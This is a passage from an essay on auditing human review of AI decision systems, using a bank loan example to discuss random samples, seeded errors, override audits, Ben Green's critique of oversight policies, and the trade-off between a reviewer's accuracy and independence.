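In the earlier bank example, the software makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 applications, and an officer with an assistant lets 506 of them through. A 5% sample would contain about 25 of those 506. If the colleague misses errors at the same rates as the officer did when working alone, 10% on easy applications and 50% on hard ones, the colleague would find about 13 of the 25, because nearly all the remaining errors are on hard applications. Unless the bank allowed for the colleague's misses, it would underestimate the number of errors the officer let through by about half.

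The procedure would also correct only 13 of the 506 wrongful refusals, so it is mainly a way to measure the review. It would take a lot of time, 250 hours for the 500 files at half an hour each. EDPS notes that when only a sample is reviewed, harm may occur before anyone looks, and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no protection. It suggests looking more often at high-risk or low-confidence cases. The bank should still choose part of the sample at random, because the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

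The two people must not share an AI assistant, because its advice could influence both of their judgements. For the same reason, the two-person rule for biometric identification is hard to satisfy when both people use one assistant. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), raters diagnosed 100 eye cases before and after seeing the answers of AMIE, Google's diagnostic model. Their scores improved, and their agreement on the leading diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%. Some of the increase reflects better answers, but some may come only from reading the same advice. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors independently agree should compare the diagnoses they wrote before seeing the model's.

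An unaided colleague is useful as an auditor because she can make different mistakes from the assisted reviewer. She does not have to be more accurate, and she may not be. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organisation plants in a reviewer's work to see how many the reviewer catches. Airports have done this for more than two decades with threat image projection. Software inserts a realistic image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a bag at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. EDPS recommends the technique because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare, and the feedback also trains them. Its account gives no figures for how much the technique improves detection.

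For a bank, the main difficulty is planting enough errors. Suppose it wants to know whether an officer misses 10% of errors or 30%. It plants some errors and sets a limit on how many she may miss. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong conclusion, assuming that all the planted errors are equally hard to catch and that missing one does not affect her chance of missing the next.

| Errors planted | Officer fails if she misses | Chance that an officer who misses 10% fails | Chance that an officer who misses 30% passes |
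|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 24% |
| 30 | 6 or more | 7% | 8% |
| 40 | 8 or more | 4% | 6% |

Ten seeded errors are therefore far too few, and 30 to 40 are about enough. If the bank plants an error in one file out of 50 and the officer reviews 20 files a day, reaching 30 errors will take 75 working days.

Comparing officers' miss rates with and without an assistant takes more seeded errors, because the bank has to estimate both rates. If officers miss 10% of errors without an assistant and 30% with one, the bank needs about 62 seeded errors in each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To distinguish 10% from 15%, it needs nearly 700 in each. It would have to pool results from many officers to get that many, which is reasonable for judging an assistant but not for judging one person.

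Seeded errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. A weapon in a suitcase is a visible object that should not be there, but the loan officer's summary left out a fact. The bank could imitate such an omission by taking a sound application and making one important document unreadable to the software but not to a person. It could also reuse real errors that an unaided colleague found in the random sample, though these will be somewhat easier to catch than average, since somebody found them.

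Planted cases also need a reliable safeguard that stops the reviewer's approval from taking effect. If a bank's test refusal reached a real applicant, the bank could apologise, but an army that planted a false target in a live system could kill someone.

### Different tools, and none

A regulator can easily require a bank to buy the assistant from another developer and verify that it has, but measured correlations between models suggest that this often removes only a small part of their shared errors. The bank also needs a second contract and has to give another company access to confidential files. It would be better to require the bank to test candidate assistants on errors its own system has made and choose the one that finds the most, whoever built it.

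A script that lists the documents the draft never cites takes less work. If the draft cites 12 of the 40, the officer could open the other 28 for ten seconds each in under five minutes, and would probably notice a letter from an employer that was scanned sideways. With 2,000 documents this would take too long, and she would need a narrower rule, such as listing only pages on which the scanning software found little text.

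All these checks depend on the reviewer still being able to do the work without AI. EDPS points to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lacked the training to fly the aircraft by hand in that situation, and all 228 people on board died. Regular unaided practice is the obvious remedy, but the evidence on how much is enough is poor. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did about 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after its introduction. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to doubt that they lost skill, but if they did, that amount of practice did not prevent it.

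When reviewers practise without AI on real patients, those patients also lose any benefit the AI brings. Hospitals can avoid this by using old cases with known outcomes. A bank could have its officers take turns as the unaided second reviewer, which would maintain their skills and let the bank use the same hours to measure the assisted reviews.

### Checking whether overrides were right

An audit cited by EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Such a rate is a poor measure of review quality, so an override audit checks afterwards whether each override was correct.

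This can still make the review look better than it is. Suppose the assisted officer catches 494 of the software's 1,000 errors and also reverses 100 correct refusals. The log will contain 594 overrides, of which 83% were right. It won't contain the other 506 errors, because she didn't override them. The bank therefore also has to audit a sample of the software's decisions that she accepted.

Correct answers can be hard to establish. If the officer reverses a refusal, the bank will eventually learn whether the applicant repaid the loan. If she upholds it, the bank makes no loan and can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, so someone has to re-examine the file and decide whether the refusal followed from the evidence and the bank's lending rules.

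An audit can also discourage the behaviour it is meant to improve. Some Polish managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged their advisers from overriding the algorithm. If the bank questions officers about wrong overrides but never about wrongly accepting the AI's recommendations, their safest choice is to accept every recommendation.

### Should the system be in use at all?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that better procedures for reviewers don't address the larger problem, which is that people are generally unable to provide the protection that oversight policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm by giving agencies a "false sense of security" about adopting flawed algorithms. An agency can answer doubts about accuracy or fairness by pointing to the reviewer, and shirk responsibility when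 something goes wrong.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. EDPS takes a similar position, calling for institutional review before deployment and saying that systems which violate fundamental rights should be banned rather than supervised.

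Michigan's unemployment fraud system supports Green's argument. Even when a person took part, 44% of the accusations were wrong, and no sensible agency would have publicly defended the system by saying that its staff caught some of the false ones. But the evidence suggests that reviewers do achieve something. Human involvement in Michigan was associated with a much lower error rate, and law students reviewing debt cases caught most of their assistant's wrong recommendations.

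Prior justification has limits too, because it does not cover a model the agency installs later. A demanding approval process may also keep out systems that would make fewer mistakes than the officials they would replace, so the agency should also have to provide evidence about its existing procedure.

### Accuracy or independence

Another objection is that it matters whether the final decision is right, not how independently the reviewer reached it. A loan applicant with a steady job gains nothing from an officer's careful, independent thought if the officer refuses the loan.

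*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on this. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

On average, people and AI together outperformed either alone in tasks where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone in tasks where the AI was better. The combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, than on decisions. People with AI generally did better than people without it, even when they did worse than the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people in many more tasks, so if this pattern holds, adding a person is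 now more likely to lower accuracy.

Oversight does not have to meet that standard, though. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: the human takes over when the system fails, the human detects the system's errors, and the human and system together perform better than either alone. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is still a test of results, but under it a wrongful air strike is worse than an unnecessary delay.

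A reviewer who is accurate today may also not stay accurate when something changes. Suppose a bank's software is wrong on 5% of applications. A deferential officer catches 20% of the errors and never reverses a correct draft. An independent officer catches 70% of the errors but reverses 4% of correct drafts.

| Software's error rate | Wrong decisions, deferential officer | Wrong decisions, independent officer |
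|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 20%, after a faulty update | 16.0% | 9.2% |

The deferential officer is the better choice until the update and a much worse one afterwards. With these invented figures, the independent officer is better once the software gets more than about 7% of applications wrong. The bank could instead keep the deferential officer and monitor the software's error rate closely, but it would need a way to recognise errors without relying on the software or on her.

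### What each view would require of a regulator

| What matters most | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's independence | Test whether reviewers catch the system's own errors while using their normal assistant | Require access to evidence the system did not select, and records of what reviewers opened and first concluded |
| Justifying the system (Green) | Require public evidence that the system is appropriate and the planned oversight works, and refuse approval without it | Reopen the approval when the system or the oversight changes |
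| Accuracy of the whole process | Compare the complete process with people alone and AI alone | Require error rates on new cases, weighted by harm, and act when they rise |

A regulator could combine most of these requirements, and the random sample of unaided reviews would supply evidence for all three. The requirements conflict when a bank shows that its software makes fewer serious errors alone than with an officer. A regulator concerned only with accuracy would let the bank remove the officer. One that put independence first would tell the bank to change how she works, and one that followed Green would ask whether the bank's evidence justified automating the decision at all. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight even if the software is more accurate alone, so a European regulator could not accept the accuracy argument in full unless legislators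 changed the law.
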